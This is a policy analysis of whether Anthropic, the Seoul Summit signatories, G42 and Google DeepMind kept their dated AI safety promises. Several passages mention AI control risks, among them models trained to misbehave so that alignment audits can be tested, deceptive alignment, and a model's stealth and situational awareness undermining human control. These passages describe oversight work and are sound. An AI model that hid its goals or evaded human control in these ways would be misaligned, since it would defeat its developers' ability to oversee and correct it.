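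This is good evidence because the system could easily have lost, though it is a little narrower than the goal. Anthropic had set out to test classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, but it reported a comparison only for the biological ones. The 24 results come from eight questions, so they are not 24 independent trials. The goal was also to match what all the participants had found together, which is harder than beating the best single entry on each question. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate too, and said in October that it planned to publish a fuller account.

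### The security research projects

Anthropic expects that it may one day be a target for the best-resourced attackers, and it set up "moonshot" projects to explore unusual defences. In February, it promised to start one to three projects by 1 April and listed seven candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system in which nobody, including researchers, works with raw model weights. It chose two, one from the list and one new.

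The project from the list was a mock research environment in which Anthropic would simulate its main workflows at very small scale under extreme security, to see how much the security measures would slow its researchers down. The simulation would include isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase required only an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

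Anthropic postponed that phase from 15 May to 30 September and announced the change ten days before the original deadline. It wanted the same people to work on its long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

This was probably a sensible choice, since fixing many known weaknesses may well protect a company more than studying a design it doubts it can use. But the analysis was only preliminary, and the four-and-a-half-month delay left Anthropic without it for most of the year in which it had hoped to learn from it.

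In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project. It had made the inventory and begun implementing the controls. It had also gone beyond the first phase's requirements by building prototype environments and running real workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. Despite its doubts in May, it now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future. It prioritized other work over the physical security controls. On the day of the report, it added the physical security of its data centres to the list of improvements due in July 2027. This makes the list more demanding but does not replace a test of how researchers would work behind physical barriers.

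The other project deals with attackers who tamper with a model after training, either to sabotage Anthropic's work or to make the model serve their own goals. If Anthropic could prove that each output came from a particular set of weights, it could detect a swapped or altered model. Anthropic built a prototype that performs this check on its live systems. It also began signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks formal proof is only one of several ways to get high assurance. The new name describes a less demanding goal, but the prototype matches what Anthropic promised.

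### The two written goals

Many of Anthropic's business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, which protect their sensitive information. But misuse is harder to detect when Anthropic keeps no data. The company promised a detailed internal report on this problem by 1 April and finished it three days early.

In the goal's short description, Anthropic said it would complete the analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". In the details underneath, it promised only to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there would not be one. On 5 May, it announced that there would be no new goal. It said it had already begun a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that a public deadline would not help because other internal processes would keep the work moving.

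Anthropic therefore kept the detailed promise but not the one in the summary. It had similarly described its 2023 pledge more generously in the announcement than in the policy. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of a Roadmap, which is to use public deadlines to push a company to do work it would otherwise neglect. Outsiders cannot read the report and have no date for the improvements.

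The policy roadmap was easier to check because Anthropic had to publish it. The company promised ambitious proposals by 1 July, built around requirements that would grow stricter as the risks increased. On 8 July, it recorded that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal. The update doesn't give the framework's publication date, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic met the deadline or missed it by up to a week, though a delay that short matters little for a policy paper. Anthropic had also promised to set new goals whenever it met the old ones, but it didn't set new policy goals until 19 October.

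The first new goal is a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence. The second is the framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic could hardly miss the second goal, because it has promised either to publish a proposal or to explain why it decided not to. It also has a head start on both goals, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, outlines possible legislation covering embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of the whole industry.

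### The goal Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company aimed to have, by 1 October 2026, a more complete and systematic way of checking that it trains Claude in line with the document and that Claude behaves accordingly. The goal had several parts, and the results differed between them.

Anthropic promised to keep the public Constitution up to date, and says it did. Originally, it had to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July, it changed the wording so that the 90 days begin only when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. Suppose Anthropic rewrites a passage on 1 March and deploys a model trained on it on 1 August. The old rule would have required it to publish the new passage by 30 May, while the new one gives it until 30 October. Anthropic called this a clarification,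 but it does give the company more time. The new rule is still reasonable, since a draft that has not shaped any deployed model affects nobody.

Anthropic also promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution. It ran this check but later stopped running it routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught. A recent repeat found nothing either. Anthropic had a good reason to stop, but it had designed the check to find problems that Claude could detect, so the check may have missed problems that Claude overlooks.

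The next part was a regular assessment of Claude's behaviour, using both ordinary behavioural tests and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic says interpretability is now an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence.

Anthropic fell short of its promise to "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments", which means trying hard to break its own case that Claude is safe. One way to do this is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the assessment catches it. Anthropic did some of this work and published the results, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The gap is significant because a clean assessment means little if nobody knows whether the method would catch a model that was hiding something. In February, Anthropic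 had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessment that did not depend on interpretability, which seem to include much of this work.

On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment, the task of getting models to behave as intended. It promised to publish more of its thinking and, at a minimum, to keep updating the public Constitution. It did not say the goal was too hard, so it has probably not broken its promise about lowering goals. But it retired the goal after the deadline, when the result was already settled, so "partly missed" would have been a more accurate label.

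The Roadmap now has no dated goal specifically for alignment. Anthropic says in its policy that the Roadmap will describe "concrete plans for making progress across Security, Alignment, Safeguards, and Policy". An undated promise to keep a document current is hardly a plan for progress, so the Roadmap will not quite match that description until Anthropic sets a new goal.

### The threshold came before the deadlines

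Anthropic timed its goals around when its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals "by that point". The schedule was always tight. Three of the original goals were due on January 1, 2027, and the largest security goal was due six months later.

Anthropic has changed its definition of this threshold twice since February. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

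As in the 2025 threshold, doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, doubling would require a gain of about 81-fold in a year. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level.

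Anthropic's view of how close it was to the threshold changed over about two weeks in successive versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing, which Zinner compared. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

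The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this, since the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

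Some earlier evidence suggested that the threshold was near. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version of that part of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The November determination is harder for outsiders to assess because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models.

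By 10 November, Anthropic had largely completed the security research projects, published the policy roadmap and built the system for finding jailbreaks. It had retired the alignment goal, and it had not reported finishing the automated investigation of attacks or the central records of AI development, both due seven weeks later. Whether this amounts to "most of the goals" depends on how one counts, but two of the missing items, monitoring its own AI development and testing its alignment methods more deeply, matter especially when AI systems do much of a company's research.

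Anthropic has not brought any deadline forward since it declared the threshold early, on the basis of expectations. It could reply that the models it was preparing for do not exist yet, so there is still time, and that is a fair reading of the Roadmap. But the purpose of declaring a threshold early is to have the protections ready when the models arrive.

### What is left of the promise at the threshold

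In its policy, Anthropic lists what it will do about automated research: complete the security research projects, monitor all critical AI development, carry out systematic alignment assessments, find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty does, and publish Risk Reports on all of this with at least one outside reviewer. Most of these items begin with plain verbs under the words "We will", so a reader could easily take them for firm commitments.

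However, Anthropic explains in a footnote that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere and does not contain "any separate or additional plans". Most of the items come from the Roadmap, where they are goals rather than hard commitments. Meeting the threshold therefore does not oblige Anthropic to finish its monitoring system by 1 January, let alone sooner.

Retiring a goal can also remove the basis for an item on the list. In the item on alignment assessments, Anthropic still promises to use interpretability and to test its auditing methods by red-teaming, but those details came from the goal about Claude's Constitution. Elsewhere, the policy requires Anthropic to include alignment evaluations in its Risk Reports, but not necessarily ones that use interpretability or test the auditing methods. Anthropic is therefore committed to less than it was before 19 October, although the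 policy's wording has not changed.

This also gets around the normal procedure for weakening the policy. Anthropic would need its board's approval to delete the item and would have to record the change, but the policy sets no such procedure for retiring a Roadmap goal. Anthropic did announce and explain its decision, but a reader would have to compare the footnote, the list and the archive to see how it affected the policy.

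The outside review is the firmest item because Anthropic sets it out separately in the policy. Anthropic must get an outside review of the whole report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic applied that threshold to its overall progress and did not name a model, so it may not have to get this review until it concludes that a particular model crosses the threshold.

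Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a higher threshold had been met. Under the new rules it did so earlier than required, which supports the case for the change. But under the new rules the declaration also requires very little of Anthropic. Zinner found the determination only in the prospectus, not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

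### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now makes its strictest commitments only on conditions about other developers. It describes three situations in an appendix to the policy.

If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

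If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay its own work until it has done so. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors falls short. For example, if four of five rivals building highly capable models have excellent safeguards and the fifth has poor ones, Anthropic does not have to match the four.

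The third is the "general upleveling" promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at similar cost. This is the most useful of the three in ordinary times, because a single better safeguard at one competitor is enough to trigger it. It is also the hardest to check, because companies keep many of their safeguards secret, Anthropic judges both the evidence and the cost, and Anthropic does not have to announce that a competitor has a better safeguard. It must compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report only if it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on that comparison to justify going ahead. None of its Roadmap updates mentions a safeguard adopted under this promise.

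### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation called for a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

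In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. These measures are separate from the training delay, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflated them and described the six-week training delay as a release delay.

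Anthropic's policy did not require the training delay. The Roadmap does not make training conditional on any of its goals. The promise to slow down when in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also did not say that Anthropic had found all its competitors to be well protected. Anthropic was using its freedom to pause in other circumstances, which it has stated explicitly since version 3.1, saying that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

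In one respect, this voluntary step achieved more than most of the Roadmap, because Anthropic held back a more capable model until its protections improved. A progression duty is supposed to guarantee that order. But Anthropic had not promised to do this, so nobody could have counted on it. Amodei also left the end of the delay to Anthropic's judgement. According to Johnson, he said that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a standard that outsiders cannot check.

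A month before the delay, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company would accept embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic then accepted a six-week delay alone, a real sacrifice in such a close race, so his conclusion was too strong if it covers short delays. It still looks right for longer ones. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to set the pace for everyone.

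## What did the Seoul signatories promise about the future, and did they deliver?

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed at Seoul to write safety frameworks, among other promises. The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish its framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies signed up just before that summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. The other promises about the future have no dates, and outsiders can hardly check them.

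### What the text requires

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, has an opening section and eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe what a framework should cover. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their models (I), set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one (IV). In the extreme, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

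These are promises to act when a model reaches a threshold. The table below lists the parts of the text that deal with change over time.

| Part of the text | What the signatories promised | Does it require them to strengthen anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening section | To publish a framework focused on severe risks by the French summit | Yes, once, if they had no framework |
| Opening section | To explain publicly, with reasons, if their approach changes | No, it permits change in either direction |
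| Paragraph V | To "continually invest" in getting better at assessing risks, defining thresholds and making safeguards effective | Yes, but with no date, amount or standard |
| Paragraph V | To have processes for finding additional safeguards | Only as needed to keep risks below the thresholds |
| Paragraph V | To contribute to emerging best practice and take it into account | No, only to consider it |
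| Paragraph VI | To review their internal accountability and governance arrangements continuously | No, only to review them |

The signatories did not promise to keep their safety frameworks up to date, though two phrases in the text could suggest that they did. The "public updates" they promised are notices explaining a change of approach, so a company that changes nothing has none to publish. The "internal accountability and governance frameworks" they promised to keep reviewing are the arrangements for who is responsible for what inside the company, not the published safety framework.

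Paragraph V comes closest to a duty to strengthen frameworks over time. It requires a company to improve its ability to manage risk, which would normally lead to a better framework eventually. But a company could spend years developing better tests without changing its framework and still comply. The part about finding additional safeguards is also weaker than the rest, because companies "will" invest, but the investment "should" include this work.

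Under the Seoul commitments, signatories must define their thresholds in advance, but after that they need not add higher ones as their models improve. Anthropic, by contrast, pledged to define the next safety level before reaching the current one.

The permission to change is broader than it first appears, because it covers the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting three general outcomes, the first of which is to identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Read literally, the numbered paragraphs are the approaches, and a company could abandon any of them if it explained why. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it carries out a paragraph but may not drop it. This fits the word "commit" in paragraph IV better, but the text does not specify who would decide which reading applies.

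### The promise with a date

The deadline required little of companies that already had frameworks. The UK government's press release at the end of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". According to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit. The other thirteen companies had a little under nine months to write one.

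On 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, the UK government added four companies to the list of signatories. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip maker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. A company could hardly write a serious framework in three days, so it is fairer to judge these four by whether they had published one by the end of the year than by whether they met the February deadline.

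The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, checked the original sixteen signatories when the deadline passed and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, broke down the same results in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short.

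METR counted twelve published frameworks in both March and December 2025. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories, which fits the Midas Project's results if the six full successes and four partial ones were the companies that had published something. The two sources therefore probably agree on the facts, although ten is the number of signatories that published in METR's count and the number that fell short in the Midas Project's. Meta and xAI are in both groups because they published frameworks that the Midas Project considered incomplete.

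The next table shows where the twenty signatories stood in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index.

| | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a frontier safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

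*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty companies failed to keep their promise, while METR names six that published no framework. METR lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The companies had promised a framework "focused on severe risks". IBM's summary does not meet that description, and METR does not count Samsung's document as a frontier framework.

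The twelve include Cohere, which a stricter count might leave out, making eleven, because according to METR its framework covers dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and does not focus solely on catastrophes. Including Samsung, as a looser count might, would make thirteen.

The total may also have risen since METR's December count. Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026 but took their figure from that count, so the figure does not show that the eight still lacked frameworks six months later.

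The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. The number of published frameworks rose from three before the Seoul summit to twelve by March 2025, then did not rise for the next nine months. Companies may have had other reasons to publish, such as keeping up with rivals or preparing for regulation, but those reasons still applied after the deadline had passed.

### The companies that did not publish

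None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reports that the people behind the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and that those companies' absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, made similar promises at home in December 2024, when they signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They pledged to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines"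 for unacceptable risk. From then on, a Chinese signatory could have used this detailed local example as a starting point for keeping its Seoul promise.

The other five companies without a frontier framework are Mistral (France), the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi), IBM and Inflection (United States), and Samsung (South Korea). South Korea co-hosted the summit where Samsung signed, and Mistral missed the deadline, which was a later summit in Paris.

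Some of these companies might argue that the promise no longer applies to them. The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that falls behind as the leading models improve may therefore no longer be covered, even if it never withdrew. That is a reasonable excuse for not running expensive tests on a weak model, but a poor one for not publishing a framework, since every company on the list signed as a developer of frontier AI and could have said publicly that it no longer was one.

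### What the published frameworks contain

The companies promised to use their frameworks to demonstrate how they had met the commitments, so publishing a framework is not enough by itself. Readers can use METR's December 2025 comparison to check two of the main requirements: the risk thresholds in paragraph II and the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

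METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Different companies lack different parts. Naver's framework, for example, has conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, and Nvidia's has conditions for halting development but not deployment. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. So six of the twenty signatories, fewer than a third, had published a framework with the main parts of what they promised.

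That figure is based on a slightly stricter test than the commitments set, because they also allow companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk or by how a model is used. The test is lenient about quality, though, because METR recorded only whether each element was present.

Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has promised to delay development only in circumstances that depend on its competitors, whereas paragraph IV makes no exception for competitors. Anthropic published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. Read literally, the text allows this change. On the stricter reading, Anthropic had no right to weaken the paragraph IV commitment, even with a published explanation.

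### The promises without a date

Shortly after the summit, one commentator went through the eight paragraphs to see which companies already complied, but did not judge paragraphs V and VI, calling them "too meta to evaluate". These two are harder to assess than a publication deadline, but some evidence would help in assessing them.

Spending is weak evidence that a company has kept paragraph V, though it is the most obvious kind. Suppose a company spends $5 million on safety testing in 2024 and the same amount in 2025. It has continually invested, but it may have fallen behind if its models became much more capable in the meantime. The signatories promised to invest in "advancing their ability", so better evidence would show that the ability had advanced.

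A company could run its 2024 tests and its 2026 tests on the same model and publish how much additional dangerous capability the newer tests found. It could also give the same group of attackers its old and new safeguards and compare how long each set took to break. Anthropic did something close to this when it compared its automated jailbreak finder with its bug bounty, though not to satisfy paragraph V.

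Revised frameworks are easier to find than comparisons of this kind. In December 2025, METR's index showed a later revision date for only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that by July 2026 these four companies and Meta had all published and updated fuller frameworks. This is some evidence of progress, but the institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, linked the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so the companies might have made the same changes without the Seoul summit.

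A revision can also weaken a framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), an article on the same index, reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A company can make its framework fuller but weaker, for example by describing its tests in more detail while committing to do less if a model fails them. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of whether companies kept to paragraph V.

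Paragraph VI is easier to keep and easier to check. It commits signatories to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to review these arrangements. An outsider can see whether a company names someone responsible for its framework and could ask for the dates and conclusions of its reviews, but can't easily judge whether the resources are sufficient. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, though it counted stated intentions.

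Paragraph VII is probably the most useful for an outsider, because in it signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. A company that has never explained how it invests in better risk assessment may still be keeping paragraph V, but it appears to be breaking paragraph VII. It can withhold details that would increase risk, or that are commercially sensitive enough to outweigh the public benefit of disclosure. But it would struggle to justify complete silence on those grounds, and it is still supposed to share the sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

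### Who has checked?

The signatories did not appoint anyone to check on them. In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, lists one update since publication, which added the new signatories in February 2025.

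METR and the Midas Project, both non-profits, did the counting described above. ITU, an official body, relied on the Midas Project's tracker to report on compliance, and Zhang and colleagues relied on METR's index. Much of what is publicly known about the dated promise therefore comes from two small organisations, either of which could stop updating its list.

On the day the four new companies joined, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched an official tool for developers to report how they follow a related set of promises, the G7's code of conduct for AI. MLex reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported the tool. The reports could contain evidence for paragraph V, but the tool's questions are about the G7 code, not the Seoul commitments.

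The Seoul text also sets nothing specific for later summits to check. The deadline was the French summit, and the companies set no new one for the February 2026 summit in India or any other date. A government at the India summit could have asked the eight companies for their overdue frameworks, but the other twelve had nothing further due by then.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration cites the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it, but it sets no deadlines.

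The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The part closest to a progression duty is a promise by policymakers, researchers and developers to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to be supported by common standards and tests that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". This is more ambitious than paragraph V because it ties the standards to the models' progress. But the three groups share the duty, so it would be hard to blame any one of them if the framework never appeared.

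On internal governance, the Paris Call is in one respect weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Under the Paris Call, developers are only "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities and adequate resources, which the Seoul signatories among them should already have. Independent oversight of that structure is new.

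The Paris signatories also went further on some other points. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier to see whether testing improves from year to year. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies promised to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas where results are urgent. The word "verification" is missing from the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

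*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK signed that statement and, two and a half years later, the Paris Call. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the new declaration lacks teeth.

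It also has the support of fewer leading developers. Canada's list has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine of each. Stanciuc reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies appear on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral promised to help create a common framework "building on existing frameworks", but according to METR's December 2025 count, it had not yet published its own.

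## What have other developers promised to add later, and did they?

Most other developers promised to review their frameworks, and only a few promised to add anything specific. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Outsiders can't confirm that it did, though it has published three revisions since that first version. xAI promised a revised policy within about three months and seems to have taken about six. Magic promised to write a full set of dangerous-capability tests, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that promise has come due. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework but gave no date, and it had apparently not finished by late November.

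### What the frameworks promise about revision

In its December 2025 survey, METR quotes the update clause in each of the twelve published frameworks. The table covers the eleven developers other than Anthropic.

| Developer | Fixed interval | Triggering event | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | At least yearly | Good reason to think the framework is inadequate or not being followed | An update |
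| OpenAI | At least yearly | None | A review |
| Amazon | At least yearly | Significant technological developments | A review, and an update if needed |
| Microsoft | Every six months | None | A discussion of possible improvements |
| G42 | Yearly | A model reaches a capability threshold | An outside review each year; a higher threshold after the event |
| Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | None | None | Nothing by any particular time |

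Google DeepMind and Meta have published new versions of their frameworks since the survey. Other clauses may have changed too, partly because California now requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks every year. OpenAI still uses the version that METR quoted.

Google DeepMind made the firmest yearly promise, saying its framework "will be updated" at least once a year. OpenAI promised only to "review and potentially update" its own. Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" every six months and warned that new research might lead it to remove requirements as well as add them.

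Amazon, G42 and Microsoft had published frameworks by March 2025, and METR's index listed no revised version of any of them that December. Microsoft should have held at least one of its discussions in those nine months, but the clause doesn't require it to publish them.

The six developers in the last row set no deadline that they could clearly miss. For example, Naver promised to update its framework "continuously" and Nvidia "regularly". Cohere says it will update its framework as it develops new practices, Meta expects to make changes, and xAI intends to.

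### G42 and the next threshold

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has the clause most like Anthropic's abandoned next-level pledge. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, G42 "will update this Framework to define a more advanced threshold" that calls for stronger deployment and security measures.

The main difference is that G42 has to act only after a model reaches the threshold, and it set no deadline. Suppose a G42 model reaches the biological threshold in March and the company defines the next threshold in September. For six months, G42 would apply its existing safeguards to a model that might already need stronger ones, with no written rule for telling when it did.

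The lack of a revision by December 2025 could mean that none of G42's models had reached a threshold, or that one had and the company had not yet acted. The yearly outside review should have produced a first result by about March 2026, but the clause doesn't require G42 to publish it.

### Google DeepMind's early 2025 target

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version of Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. It described the framework as exploratory and said, "We aim to have this initial framework fully implemented by early 2025."

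The framework set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind would develop "early warning evaluations" and apply a mitigation plan if a model triggered one. Dragan and colleagues also expected to add higher thresholds and new domains, and to keep working out which safeguards each threshold needed.

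Full implementation would therefore have required at least working tests for all four domains and a plan ready for a model that triggered them. But Google DeepMind did not define the term, so the target is hard to check. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that the document often used the word "aim" and never "commit", and complained that the safeguards were not yet tied to test results or any other condition.

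Google DeepMind published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, which counts as early 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that this was shortly before the Paris summit, the deadline in the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind said at the time that it was using the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0.

This is some evidence that the company met its target, but a company can use a framework without having implemented all of it. Publishing a new version doesn't show full implementation either, because a company can replace a framework it has only partly carried out, which makes the unfinished parts harder to trace. It is fair to say that Google DeepMind applied the framework and revised it on time, but whether it "fully implemented" the first version is unknown.

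### What Google DeepMind's revisions added and removed

Google DeepMind kept its broader promise to extend the framework to new domains. In version 2.0, it addressed deceptive alignment, where a model hides that its goals differ from those its developers intended. By version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, it had added thresholds for harmful manipulation and broadened biosecurity to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) also described its risk assessments in more detail and said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats.

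Google DeepMind made the latest revision to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, about five months before the yearly update promised in version 3.0 was due. This version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for "significant" harm set below the existing thresholds for "severe" harm. A model that reaches one of these lower thresholds goes through a similar assessment to a model at the higher threshold, but the response is lighter.

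One of these two new levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its circumstances, which together might let it undermine human control.

Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for models that cross a misuse threshold. Earlier versions of its framework recommended the second of RAND's five security levels, which METR describes as meant to stop most professional opportunistic attacks. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds defences against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, including background checks for staff with sensitive access and a 24-hour response team. RAND's third level covers insiders and cybercrime syndicates, so the new standard goes part of the way from the second level to the third.

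*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal post by a member of GovAI's team, calls the revision a meaningful improvement but points out that the new weapons threshold differs from the existing one only in the word "significant", which the framework barely explains. It also describes the stealth threshold as vague and the new governance section as thin, since Google DeepMind does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

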